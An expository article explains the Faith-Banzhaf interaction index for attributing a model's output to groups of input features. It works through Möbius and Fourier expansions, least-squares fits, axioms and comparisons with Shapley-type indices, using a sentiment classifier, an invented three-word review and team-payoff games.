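# The Faith-Banzhaf interaction index: attributing a model's output to groups of features, and estimating it with few model calls

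## Masked inputs, and two ways to write a model's output as a sum

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input. For a text classifier, the parts are usually words, and a word's score measures how much it raised or lowered the output. Many attribution methods treat the model as a black box. They alter the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. The Faith-Banzhaf interaction index is one of these methods, and it scores small groups of words as well as single words. It uses mathematics about functions of sets that is much older than language models.

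In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to a BERT language model tuned to tell favourable text from unfavourable. The model returned a score of +0.98. The problem is to work out which words, alone or together, produced that score.

The usual answer is to score each word by its Shapley value, which comes from a game-theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A poster by Kang and colleagues lists the values as +0.32 for "never", +0.31 for "impress", +0.19 for "fails", +0.10 for "to", +0.05 for "Her" and +0.01 for "acting". They add up, as they should, to the full sentence's score of 0.98. But it is odd that "never" comes out as the most favourable word and "fails" as mildly favourable, because the classifier gives each a strongly negative score on its own. Masking "never" also lowers the score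 by 1.94, to −0.96, and that fall is six times the word's Shapley value. "Never" raises the score a lot when "fails" is present and lowers it otherwise, and a single number for the word cannot represent both effects.

### From a model to a value function

Masking turns a model and one input into a simpler object, a function v on sets of features called the value function. We split the input into n features, choose a set S to keep, mask the rest, and run the model on what remains. The output is the number v(S). The name "value function" comes from cooperative game theory, where the features are players and v(S) is what the coalition S can earn by itself. Because the input is fixed, v(S) depends only on which features we keep, and anything we learn about v applies only to that input.

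Someone has to choose how to mask a feature. For text, Kang and colleagues replaced each masked word with the placeholder token for an unknown word. A table of medical measurements has no obvious blank value, so for a breast cancer classifier they filled the masked entries with values from other patients and averaged the model's outputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a later method from much of the same group, divided a photograph into a 6-by-8 grid and blurred the masked cells.

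Defining v also requires choosing which number to take from the model's output. For a classifier, this is commonly the logit of a class, the raw score that the model computes before converting scores to probabilities. For a model that writes text, a common choice is the log-probability of the original answer. For example, the model first describes the whole photograph ("A dog playing with a basketball"), and v(S) then measures how likely that same description remains when most of the picture is blurred. The masking method is also part of the definition, so blacking out the cells instead of blurring them may change v and every score computed from it.

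Features can also be training data or parts of the model. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, treat removing words, training data and model components as the same operation. For example, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, let S be a set of training images, so computing a single value of v requires training a new model. They also let S be a set of attention heads, the units through which a language model passes information between word positions. Masking a head means setting its output to zero, and v(S) is the resulting model's accuracy on a set of American history questions.

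Here, S is the set of kept features. *SPEX* defines S as the masked words in one paragraph and as the kept words in the next. Defining S as the masked features would reverse some of the signs below.

### The effect of one word, and of two

The poster's numbers are nearly enough to write out v in full for the three words that matter, "never", "fails" and "impress". The table leaves out the sentence's other three words and assigns everything the poster reports for groups of three or more words to these three together. This simplification affects only the last row, where v is 0.96 instead of the sentence's real 0.98. Columns a and F give the same eight values in two other forms, which the following sections explain.

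| Words in the group | v, keeping only these words | Möbius coefficient a | Fourier coefficient F |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.376 |
| never | −0.80 | −0.80 | +0.046 |
| fails | −0.96 | −0.96 | +0.084 |
| impress | +0.59 | +0.59 | −0.286 |
| never, fails | −0.89 | +0.87 | +0.541 |
| never, impress | −0.96 | −0.75 | +0.136 |
| fails, impress | −0.95 | −0.58 | +0.179 |
| never, fails, impress | +0.96 | +2.59 | −0.324 |

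The basic measure of an effect is the discrete derivative. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, the paper that gave the Faith-Banzhaf index its name, define it for a single feature i, given that the features in T are already present, as

Δ_i v(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

This is the change in output when i is added to T. Adding "never" to "fails" and "impress" raises the score by 0.96 − (−0.95) = 1.91, while adding it to "impress" alone lowers the score by 1.55.

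For two features i and j the discrete derivative is

Δ_{ij} v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

It measures how much the presence of j changes the effect of i. With "impress" present, adding "fails" changes the effect of "never" from −1.55 to +1.91, so the joint effect of the two words is 3.46. A value of zero means that the two effects add.

The effect of a word thus depends on its company, and a single score has to average over companies somehow. The Banzhaf value takes the plain average over all masks of the other features:

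B(i) = 2^(−(n−1)) Σ_{T not containing i} [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

For "never" the four effects are −0.80, +0.07, −1.55 and +1.91, and their average is −0.09. The Shapley value averages the same four numbers with more weight on the masks that keep none or all of the other words, which gives +0.12. The two averages have opposite signs, so whether "never" counts as a favourable word depends on the weighting. Neither average describes the individual effects well, because they range from −1.55 to +1.91.

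### Products: the Möbius transform

An alternative is to keep all the information and arrange it better. Let x_i be 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it does not. Every value function is then a polynomial in these variables, with one term for each group of features:

v(x) = Σ_S a(S) Π_{i∈S} x_i.

The product for S equals 1 when every feature in S is present and 0 otherwise, so it behaves like a logical AND. To find v for a given mask, add up the coefficients of all the groups that lie wholly inside it: v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} a(T). The coefficients come from the Möbius transform, which runs the sum backwards with alternating signs:

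a(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T).

In words, a(S) is what the group S contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller parts, with everything else masked. It is also the discrete derivative of S at the empty mask. For "never" and "fails", a(S) is −0.89 + 0.80 + 0.96 + 0 = 0.87.

The classifier gives "never" and "fails" together a score of −0.89, even though the coefficient for the pair is +0.87. The coefficient is positive because the words' separate scores add up to −1.76, which is more unfavourable than their score together, and +0.87 corrects the difference. Kang and colleagues describe the two words as negative one by one and profoundly positive in combination, which is true of the coefficient but not of the score. The score becomes favourable only when "impress" is added, and the coefficient of +2.59 accounts for that reversal.

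The Banzhaf value has a short formula in these coefficients:

B(i) = Σ_{S containing i} a(S) / 2^(|S|−1).

When i is present, the product for S is nonzero only if the other |S| − 1 features are present too, which happens in one mask out of 2^(|S|−1). For "never", weighting each a(S) by that fraction gives −0.80 + (0.87 − 0.75)/2 + 2.59/4, or −0.09 again. The Shapley value instead divides each a(S) by |S|, an equal share for every member of the group. The score for "never" is then positive because it includes a third of the +2.59 rather than a quarter.

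### Parities: the Fourier transform

The second way to write v as a sum replaces the AND of a group with its parity. The parity function of a group T equals +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the features in T and −1 if it keeps an odd number. In symbols it is (−1)^|S∩T|. The Fourier transform over masks, and its inverse, are

F(T) = 2^(−n) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| v(S),

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T).

F(T) is the average, over all masks, of v times the parity of T. It is large when the output tends to rise and fall with that parity. F of the empty group is the average of v, here −0.376. The pair "never" and "fails" has the largest coefficient in the table, +0.541, because the scores follow the pair's parity almost exactly when "impress" is present. The text then scores high when both words are present or both are absent, and low when only one is present.

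Parity functions are useful because they are orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different ones averages to zero over all masks. If we multiply the parities of two different groups, T and U, the features common to both cancel, leaving the parity of the features that belong to exactly one group. We can choose any of these remaining features and pair each mask with the mask that differs only in that feature. The product is +1 for one mask in each pair and −1 for the other, so the average is zero. This average gives every mask the same weight, 1/2^n, a convention that *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) makes explicit. Under unequal weights, the pairs would no longer cancel in general.

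Orthogonality brings with it Parseval's identity, which *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) states in this setting:

2^(−n) Σ_S v(S)² = Σ_T F(T)².

The squared coefficients of the nonempty groups add up to the variance of v over random masks, so each of these groups accounts for a definite share of the variance. In the table, the pair "never" and "fails" accounts for 54%, and the three single-word terms together account for 17%.

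This bookkeeping doesn't work for Möbius coefficients, because the products overlap. The product for S times the product for T equals 1 whenever the mask keeps everything in both groups, so its average is 2^(−|S∪T|), which is never zero. In practice, this overlap makes Möbius coefficients sensitive to noise. Suppose each measured value of v has an independent error of typical size σ. A Möbius coefficient for a group of six words adds and subtracts 64 such values, so its error is about 8σ, whereas a Fourier coefficient in a six-word sentence averages 64 values and has an error of about σ/8. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues say this amplification is why their earlier algorithm, which worked with Möbius coefficients directly, failed in practice.

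### From one sum to the other

Fortunately one can compute in parities and read the result in products. A single parity factor (−1)^(x_i) equals 1 − 2x_i, since both are 1 at x_i = 0 and −1 at x_i = 1. The parity function of T is therefore the product of (1 − 2x_i) over the features in T, and multiplying out gives

Π_{i∈T} (1 − 2x_i) = Σ_{S⊆T} (−2)^|S| Π_{i∈S} x_i.

Put this into the Fourier sum for v and collect everything that multiplies the product for one group S. Every T that contains S supplies a term (−2)^|S| F(T). A function has only one expansion in products, so the total must be the Möbius coefficient:

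a(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T⊇S} F(T).

Only the pair itself and the trio contain both "never" and "fails", so the calculation is 4 × (0.541 − 0.324) ≈ 0.87, which matches the table.

The opposite substitution, x_i = (1 − (−1)^(x_i))/2, turns products into parities. The AND of two features, an example in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), becomes a quarter of the sum 1 − χ_1 − χ_2 + χ_12, where χ stands for a parity function. In general,

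F(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ_{S⊇T} a(S) / 2^|S|.

For a single feature, the right-hand side is the Banzhaf formula times −1/2, so B(i) = −2F({i}). The minus sign appears because the feature's parity function drops to −1 when the feature is present. If S were the set of masked features instead, F would change sign for every group of odd size.

### Sparse and low-degree functions

Both transforms turn 2^n values into 2^n coefficients, and without further assumptions, computing either one takes at least 2^n model calls. If one mask is untried, v could take any value there, and changing that value by δ moves every Fourier coefficient up or down by δ/2^n. Six words need 64 calls, twenty words need about a million, and a prompt of 8,000 words needs 2^8000. Kang and colleagues remark that nobody could interpret that many coefficients anyway.

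Assuming that v is sparse and low-degree makes the problem more manageable. A function is sparse if all but a few of its Fourier coefficients are close to zero, and low-degree if the large ones belong to small groups of features. For a film review, this means the model's verdict depends mostly on a modest number of single words, pairs and triples, and hardly at all on whether forty particular words appear together. Low degree alone would not make long inputs manageable, because a thousand features have about 167 million groups of one, two or three. Sparsity reduces the number of coefficients worth finding, but we still have to work out which ones they are.

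Both properties also make sense for Möbius coefficients. The conversion formulas sum only over groups that contain the given one, so if F is zero for all groups above some size, a is zero for them too, and vice versa. Sparsity can be lost, because a single parity function of k features expands into 2^k products, which is eight for a triple and over a million for a group of twenty. A function with few Fourier coefficients therefore has few Möbius coefficients only if its groups are also small.

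Experiments suggest that some real models behave this way. Kang and colleagues computed all the coefficients for three models with about twenty features each, and a few thousand out of roughly a million were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly.

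## The index defined and computed for a three-word review

Even a few thousand coefficients are too many for a person to read, so the Faith-Banzhaf index shortens the explanation by limiting the size of its feature groups. We choose a maximum order ℓ, say two, and find the polynomial closest to v whose terms each involve at most ℓ features.

Formally, the index gives a score E_S to every group S of at most ℓ features, the empty group included. The scores are the numbers that minimise

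Σ_S (v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤ℓ} E_T)².

The outer sum runs over all 2^n masks, and every mask has the same weight. The inner sum is the explanation's prediction for the mask S, which is the total score of all the groups that S keeps whole. The empty group's score is part of every prediction, so it acts as an intercept.

The Möbius coefficients are added by the same rule and reproduce v exactly, so if ℓ equals n, they are the solution and the error is zero. If ℓ is smaller, there are fewer scores than masks, so in general some predictions must be wrong. The solution is then the set of scores with the smallest squared error. This set is always unique, because two different sets of scores never give the same predictions on every mask.

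Here, "faithful" means only that the explanation predicts v well on average over all masks. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance of v over random masks that the predictions account for. A high R² does not guarantee a good prediction for any particular mask, even the one that keeps the whole input.

An invented example is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose a classifier reads the three-word review "Never fails. Superb." and its outputs under masking happen to follow

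v = −x_1 − 2x_2 + x_3 + 4x_1x_2 + 2x_1x_2x_3,

where x_1 stands for "never", x_2 for "fails" and x_3 for "superb". "Never" and "fails" each lower the score when they stand alone, and "superb" raises it. The term 4x_1x_2 makes "never fails" favourable as a phrase, and the last term adds 2 when all three words are present. The full review scores 4.

### Why the best fit is a cut-off Fourier sum

In an appendix to *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues use Parseval's identity to derive a way of minimising the error without solving a regression with 2^n rows.

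Let g be any polynomial of degree at most ℓ, with Fourier coefficients G(T). By the conversion formulas, G(T) is zero for every group T with more than ℓ features, and choosing g is equivalent to choosing the other coefficients freely.

Now apply Parseval's identity to the difference v − g:

2^(−n) Σ_S (v(S) − g(S))² = Σ_{|T|≤ℓ} (F(T) − G(T))² + Σ_{|T|>ℓ} F(T)².

The second sum on the right does not contain g at all. The first is zero if G(T) = F(T) for every group of size ℓ or less, and otherwise it is positive. So the best polynomial of degree ℓ keeps the Fourier coefficients of v up to that size, unchanged, and drops the rest. The dropped coefficients also give the error that remains, which means that

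R² = Σ_{1≤|T|≤ℓ} F(T)² / Σ_{|T|≥1} F(T)².

It remains to turn the parities back into products. The conversion from Fourier to Möbius coefficients holds for any function on masks, and hence for g. Applied to g, it gives the scores:

E_S = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T⊇S, |T|≤ℓ} F(T).

The formula uses only the Fourier coefficients of groups of at most ℓ features. For a long input, this excludes nearly all of the 2^n coefficients.

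The proof depends on the equal weights. With unequal ones, keeping F(T) unchanged would in general no longer be the best choice.

### The review at order one and order two

The table gives the Fourier coefficients of the invented review and the scores for each possible ℓ. The last column repeats the coefficients in the formula for v, as always happens when ℓ = n.

| Group | F | Score, ℓ = 1 | Score, ℓ = 2 | Score, ℓ = 3 |
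|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (intercept) | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| never | −0.75 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| fails | −0.25 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| superb | −0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| never, fails | 1.25 | | 5 | 4 |
| never, superb | 0.25 | | 1 | 0 |
| fails, superb | 0.25 | | 1 | 0 |
| never, fails, superb | −0.25 | | | 2 |

For example, the only group that contains "never" at ℓ = 1 is the word by itself, so its score is −2 × (−0.75) = 1.5. At ℓ = 2, the sum also includes the two pairs that contain "never", so the score is −2 × (−0.75 + 1.25 + 0.25) = −1.5.

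The predictions follow by addition:

| Words kept | v | Prediction, ℓ = 1 | Prediction, ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| never | −1 | 0 | −1.25 |
| fails | −2 | −1 | −2.25 |
| superb | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| never, fails | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| never, superb | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| fails, superb | −1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| never, fails, superb | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |

The order-one explanation is poor. The squared Fourier coefficients of the single words add up to 1.1875 and those of all the nonempty groups to 2.9375, so R² is 0.40. The explanation predicts 2 for the full review, half the true score, and gets the sign wrong for "fails" with "superb".

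Adding pairs raises R² to 0.98. Every prediction is now too high or too low by exactly 0.25, because the only missing term is the parity function of all three words, whose coefficient is −0.25. The prediction for the full input is 3.75 instead of 4. This close fit is not very informative about the model, because with seven scores for eight values of v, an order-two fit is good for almost any function of three features. For the real classifier in the previous section, the values for "never", "fails" and "impress" give an R² of 0.17 at order one and 0.81 at order two, and every order-two prediction is off by 0.32. On inputs with hundreds of features, pairs are a tiny fraction of all groups, so a high R² at order two would be much more informative.

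### The same scores from the products

Tsai and colleagues state the index in Möbius coefficients instead:

E_S = a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) Σ_{T⊃S, |T|>ℓ} (1/2)^(|T|−|S|) C(|T|−|S|−1, ℓ−|S|) a(T),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. The formula looks forbidding, but it follows from the Fourier form in a few lines. Write each F(T) in terms of Möbius coefficients and collect everything that multiplies a(R), for one group R that contains S. The result is (1/2)^(|R|−|S|) times an alternating count of the groups T that lie between S and R and have at most ℓ members. If R itself has at most ℓ members, the count runs over all the groups in between and cancels to zero, except when R = S. If R is larger, the count stops early, and the part that fails to cancel is the binomial coefficient with its sign.

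In words, each score starts from the group's own Möbius coefficient. The index then spreads every product that is too large for the explanation over the smaller groups inside it. The only such product at order two is 2x_1x_2x_3, and the polynomial of degree two closest to it is

0.25 − 0.5(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + (x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3).

Adding this to the other four terms of v gives the order-two scores. Each single word's score falls by 0.5, each pair's score rises by 1, and the intercept becomes 0.25.

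The order-two explanation gives "never" and "superb" a joint score of 1, although v has no term for the product of those two words alone. The two words interact only when "fails" is present; otherwise their effects add. The score of 1 is their share of a three-word effect, but a reader can't tell from the order-two explanation whether it comes from that or from an effect of the pair alone.

### The Banzhaf interaction index, and why "never" changes sign

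For groups of the largest allowed size, the formula simplifies. No group of at most ℓ features contains S except S itself, so the sum has one term:

E_S = (−2)^|S| F(S), for |S| = ℓ.

This is the Banzhaf interaction index of S, the average of the discrete derivative Δ_S v(T) over all masks T of the other features. To see why, write the discrete derivative out as a signed sum of values of v. As T runs over the masks of the other features, each of the 2^n masks R appears exactly once, with the sign (−1)^(|S|−|R∩S|). Dividing by the number of masks T, which is 2^(n−|S|), gives

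2^(−(n−|S|)) Σ_R (−1)^(|S|−|R∩S|) v(R) = (−2)^|S| F(S).

The joint effect of "never" and "fails" is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 when "superb" is absent and 4 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 6 when it is present. The average is 5, the score in the table. At order one, the scores are the ordinary Banzhaf values.

Smaller groups are different, because their scores depend on ℓ. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, give a formula that makes the dependence plain. With equal mask weights it reads

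E_S = Σ_{T⊇S, |T|≤ℓ} (−1/2)^(|T|−|S|) I(T),

where I(T) is the Banzhaf interaction index of T. At order two, a single word's score is therefore its Banzhaf value minus half the interaction index of every pair it belongs to. For "never" this is 1.5 − 5/2 − 1/2 = −1.5.

The score for "never" changes sign because the two explanations measure different effects, so neither is in error. Adding "never" changes the output by −1 on an empty mask, by 3 when "fails" is present, by −1 when "superb" is present and by 5 when both are. The average is 1.5, and an explanation without pairs can show little more than that. An explanation with pairs assigns the effect of combining "never" with the other words to the pair scores, so the word's own score describes its effect when neither of them is present. The true value of that effect is −1, but the order-two polynomial gives −1.5 because it has to fit all eight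 masks at once.

We can also see this with calculus by letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1, so that x_i = 1/2 means feature i is half present. The order-two score of "never" is the slope of the fitted polynomial in the direction of x_1 where every variable is 0, and this slope is negative. Its Banzhaf value is the slope in the same direction where every variable is 1/2, which is positive.

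A statement such as "the word 'never' has a Faith-Banzhaf score of −1.5" is therefore incomplete without the order ℓ. Two explanations of the same output can be compared word by word only if they use the same order. Explanations of different orders are still consistent with each other. Marichal and Mathonet prove in the 2010 paper that the best polynomial of degree ℓ is the only one of that degree with the same Banzhaf interaction indices as v for all groups of up to ℓ features. The order-two polynomial therefore still gives "never" an average effect of 1.5.

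For the same reason, we can compute the order-one explanation from the order-two explanation without calling the model again. Polynomials of degree one are also polynomials of degree two, so fitting a degree-two polynomial to the model and then a degree-one polynomial to that result gives the same answer as fitting degree one directly. The order-one score for "never" is −1.5 + 5/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. We can't compute the order-two explanation from the order-one explanation, because the order-one explanation doesn't contain the pair scores. Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, use this nesting to solve a related problem for continuous functions, one degree at a time.

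### An older problem under a new name

This mathematics originated outside machine learning. The Banzhaf value, which game theorists use to measure a player's power, is named after John Banzhaf, who wrote about weighted voting in 1965. According to Marichal and Mathonet, Guillermo Owen was the first to propose a measure of how two players interact, in 1972. He averaged the discrete derivative of a pair over coalitions of the other players and called the result the pair's "co-value". Murofushi and Soneda arrived at the same definition in 1993 and interpreted it as a degree of interaction. Later in the 1990s Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended the idea to groups of any size, and in 1999 they published axioms for the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices.

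The approximation problem has a separate origin. In 1992 Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman asked how best to approximate a pseudo-Boolean function (a real-valued function of 0/1 variables) by a polynomial of lower degree. They used the plain squared error over all inputs, the criterion at the start of this section. As Marichal and Mathonet recount, Hammer and Holzman found explicit solutions for degrees one and two and noticed that the coefficients of the degree-one solution were the Banzhaf values. In 2000 Grabisch, Jean-Luc Marichal and Roubens solved the problem for every degree and showed that the leading coefficients are the Banzhaf interaction indices.

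The scores were therefore available more than twenty years before anyone called them Faith-Banzhaf. Tsai and colleagues introduced that name in 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published their paper the following year. They took the formula from the 2000 solution and said that the index had appeared before "in other guises". Their contribution was to place the index in a larger family of least-squares indices for explaining models and to ask which axioms uniquely determine it.

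### Four axioms

Tsai and colleagues characterise the index by four requirements. Each is easy to check on the invented review.

Linearity requires that if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, we can split v into its first four terms and 2x_1x_2x_3, compute the order-two scores of each part, and add them to get the scores of v, as we did above.

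Symmetry requires interchangeable features to get equal scores, both individually and in groups with the same other features. Two features are interchangeable if adding either one to any mask of the remaining features gives the same output. For example, if the coefficient of "fails" is changed from −2 to −1, "fails" becomes interchangeable with "never". At order two, both words then score −1.5, and each scores 1 when paired with "superb".

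Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero, and so does every group that contains it. If we added the word "the" to the review and v ignored it, "the" and every group containing it would score zero, and the other words' scores would not change.

Generalized 2-efficiency applies when two features i and j are merged into one, so that a mask must keep both or drop both. The merged feature's score must equal the sum of the scores of i and j. Its joint score with a further group S must likewise equal the joint score of i and S plus that of j and S. Merged into one unit, "never fails" changes the output by 1 when "superb" is absent and by 3 when it is present. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 2, which equals the 1.5 + 0.5 of the separate words. At order two, the merged unit and "superb" have a joint score of 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which equals the 1 + 1 of the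 separate pairs.

The last axiom applies only to groups of the largest allowed size, and the equality can fail badly for smaller groups. At order two, "never" and "fails" have single scores of −1.5 and −2.5, a total of −4, while the glued unit scores 1. Lower-order scores therefore may not add up between a version of a text split into words and one split into phrases.

Ordinary efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the output on the full input minus the output on the empty one, is not among the four. In the invented review that difference is 4, but the scores other than the intercept add up to 3.5 at both order one and order two, even though R² rises from 0.40 to 0.98. The pairs cannot affect the difference because a parity function of an even number of features is +1 on both the full mask and the empty one. The missing 0.5 all comes from the group of three. Efficiency and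 a good fit over all masks are separate goals, and an index that must satisfy efficiency, such as Faith-Shap, has to weight the masks differently.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Tsai and colleagues define a Faith-Interaction index as any index whose scores minimise a weighted version of the squared error. Every mask must have a positive weight, and only the empty and full masks may have an infinite one, which forces the explanation to be exact on those masks. They prove that, for three or more features, the index with equal weights is the only one in this family that satisfies all four axioms.

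Every index in the family satisfies linearity, so that axiom rules none of them out. Symmetry holds exactly when the weight of a mask depends only on how many features it keeps. Adding the dummy axiom narrows the finite weightings to a family with two free parameters, a and b. If the weights sum to 1, a is the total weight of the masks that keep a given feature, and b is that of the masks that keep two given features.

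Generalized 2-efficiency fixes a and b. By a result of Grabisch and Roubens, the axioms require the top-order scores to be Banzhaf interaction indices. Tsai and colleagues then set ℓ = 1 and let v be a single product of r features. Each feature in the product has a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(r−1), and every other feature has a value of zero. Least squares can reproduce these values for every r only if a = 1/2 and b = 1/4. More generally, the masks that keep k given features must have a total weight of 1/2^k. This holds when each feature is present independently with probability 1/2, which makes all masks equally likely.

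The theorem fails with only two features, because we can then move weight from the two masks that keep one feature to the empty and full masks, in equal parts, without changing the features' scores.

In the paper's comparison of indices, the Banzhaf interaction index also satisfies all four of the theorem's axioms, so someone can accept the axioms without using Faith-Banzhaf. The two indices agree on the largest groups, but the Banzhaf interaction index gives "never" a score of 1.5 whatever ℓ is. Only the added requirement of a least-squares fit determines the choice between them.

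That demand is justified if we want to add the scores up. Adding the invented review's Banzhaf interaction indices up to order two by the rule for Faith-Banzhaf scores gives a prediction of 10.75 for the full review: 0.25 from the average output, which serves as the intercept, 3.5 from the single words and 7 from the pairs. The true score is 4. Marichal and Mathonet show that the older index's values are the right coefficients when each variable is x_i − 1/2 instead of x_i. With those variables, the values predict 3.75, as Faith-Banzhaf does. The two indices describe the same polynomial, but Faith-Banzhaf starts from the empty input, so a reader can build up a prediction by adding the scores of the groups that are present.

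The theorem also assumes squared error, and it doesn't establish that all masks should have equal weight. The equal weights follow from generalized 2-efficiency, so the argument for them is only as strong as the case for that axiom. Someone who cares mostly about small changes to the full review has little reason to accept the axiom, because equal weights give half the total weight to masks that remove at least two of the three words.

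## An eleven-person team: the index compared with its rivals

Other interaction indices start from other axioms, and a larger example than the three-word review shows how far their scores can differ. Tsai and colleagues use a team of eleven people. One person alone can't do the task and earns nothing. In a larger team, each member adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair of members costs p, the probability that the two fail to cooperate:

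v(S) = |S| − p·C(|S|, 2) if |S| ≥ 2, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation with pairs should give each person a score of about 1 and each pair a score of about −p. The polynomial |S| − p·C(|S|, 2) has coefficients of exactly 1 and −p, and it is wrong only for the eleven one-person teams, where it gives 1 instead of 0. The indices differ in how much weight they give those teams.

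### Four rival indices

Like the Banzhaf interaction index, the Shapley interaction index averages a group's discrete derivative over all masks of the other features, but with unequal weights:

E_S = Σ_{T disjoint from S} [|T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] Δ_S v(T).

These weights give every size of T the same total weight, so the few very small and very large masks count much more than in the Banzhaf index. For a single feature, the result is the Shapley value. Neither index depends on the order ℓ.

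The Shapley-Taylor index, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does depend on ℓ. A group smaller than ℓ gets its discrete derivative at the empty mask, Δ_S v(∅), which is its Möbius coefficient. A group of size ℓ gets

E_S = ℓ Σ_{T disjoint from S} [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] Δ_S v(T).

The name comes from the Taylor series. The small groups supply the derivatives at the starting point, and the largest groups absorb the remainder.

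Faith-Shap is a least-squares index like Faith-Banzhaf, but with unequal mask weights. A mask that keeps |S| features, with at least one kept and one dropped, has a weight proportional to

1 / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

and the empty and full masks have infinite weight, so the explanation must be exact on both. At order one, this gives the Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only least-squares index of their family that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency.

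At order two, every one of these indices scores a pair by a weighted average of its joint effect Δ_{ij} v(T). In the team game this effect takes only three values, depending on how many other people are present:

| Others present | Joint effect of a pair | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Both Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 − p | 10.0% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
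| one | −1 − p | 10.0% | 16.4% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| two or more | −p | 80.0% | 65.5% | 87.3% | 98.0% |

A pair's score is therefore −p, plus twice the weight in the first row, minus the weight in the second.

### What each index gives the team

Tsai and colleagues report these scores at order two:

| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |
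| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each person a score of zero because a person alone earns nothing. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the full team's payoff, so the 55 pairs must account for all of it. With p = 0.1 that payoff is 5.5, so each pair scores +0.1, as if pairing people helped. With p = 0.2 the full team earns zero, so every score is zero. The explanation therefore predicts a payoff of zero for every team, although a team of five earns 3.

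The Shapley interaction index raises every pair's score by 0.1 because it gives a tenth of the weight to the pair's joint effect when nobody else is present, which is 2 − p. At p = 0.1, this increase happens to cancel the loss from non-cooperation.

With p = 0.2, the Banzhaf interaction index gives each person a score of only 0.009 and each pair −0.2137. A person's score is near zero because a person typically joins five others, gaining 1 and losing 5 × 0.2 = 1. Tsai and colleagues call this result misleading because it suggests that teams can only do harm. Faith-Banzhaf gives pairs the same scores, but a person's score is the Banzhaf value minus half the sum of that person's ten pair scores, or 0.009 + 5 × 0.2137 ≈ 1.08.

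Faith-Shap comes closest to the suggested values of 1 and −p. That doesn't make it the better predictor. The payoffs for p = 0.1 and the predictions from the scores, including Faith-Banzhaf's intercept of −0.24, are:

| Team size | Payoff | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 1.00 |
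| 6 | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.36 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.45 | 4.50 |
| 11 | 5.50 | 5.35 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

Faith-Banzhaf is nearly exact for teams of five and six, which make up 45% of all teams, but its estimate for the full team is off by 0.15. Faith-Shap gives the correct value for the full team but is 0.14 too low for mid-sized teams. Over all 2,048 teams, R² is 0.99 for Faith-Banzhaf and 0.97 for Faith-Shap. With p = 0.2, the R² values are 0.97 and 0.87.

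### A family with a wind turbine

In the second game of Tsai and colleagues, cooperation pays. A family of eleven owns one wind turbine, and each turbine brings in 3 units of revenue. A single member who joins the business runs the existing turbine at no cost and earns 3. If two or more join, they build a turbine each, at a total cost of |S| + 2 ln(|S| + 1). The logarithm represents a discount for building several at once. Their payoff is

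v(S) = 2|S| − 2 ln(|S| + 1) for |S| ≥ 2.

The paper prints this formula with a plus sign before the logarithm, but a minus sign fits the reported scores and follows from the stated cost.

| Index, order two | Person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | −0.29 |
| Shapley interaction | 1.55 | −0.12 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.65 | 0.09 |

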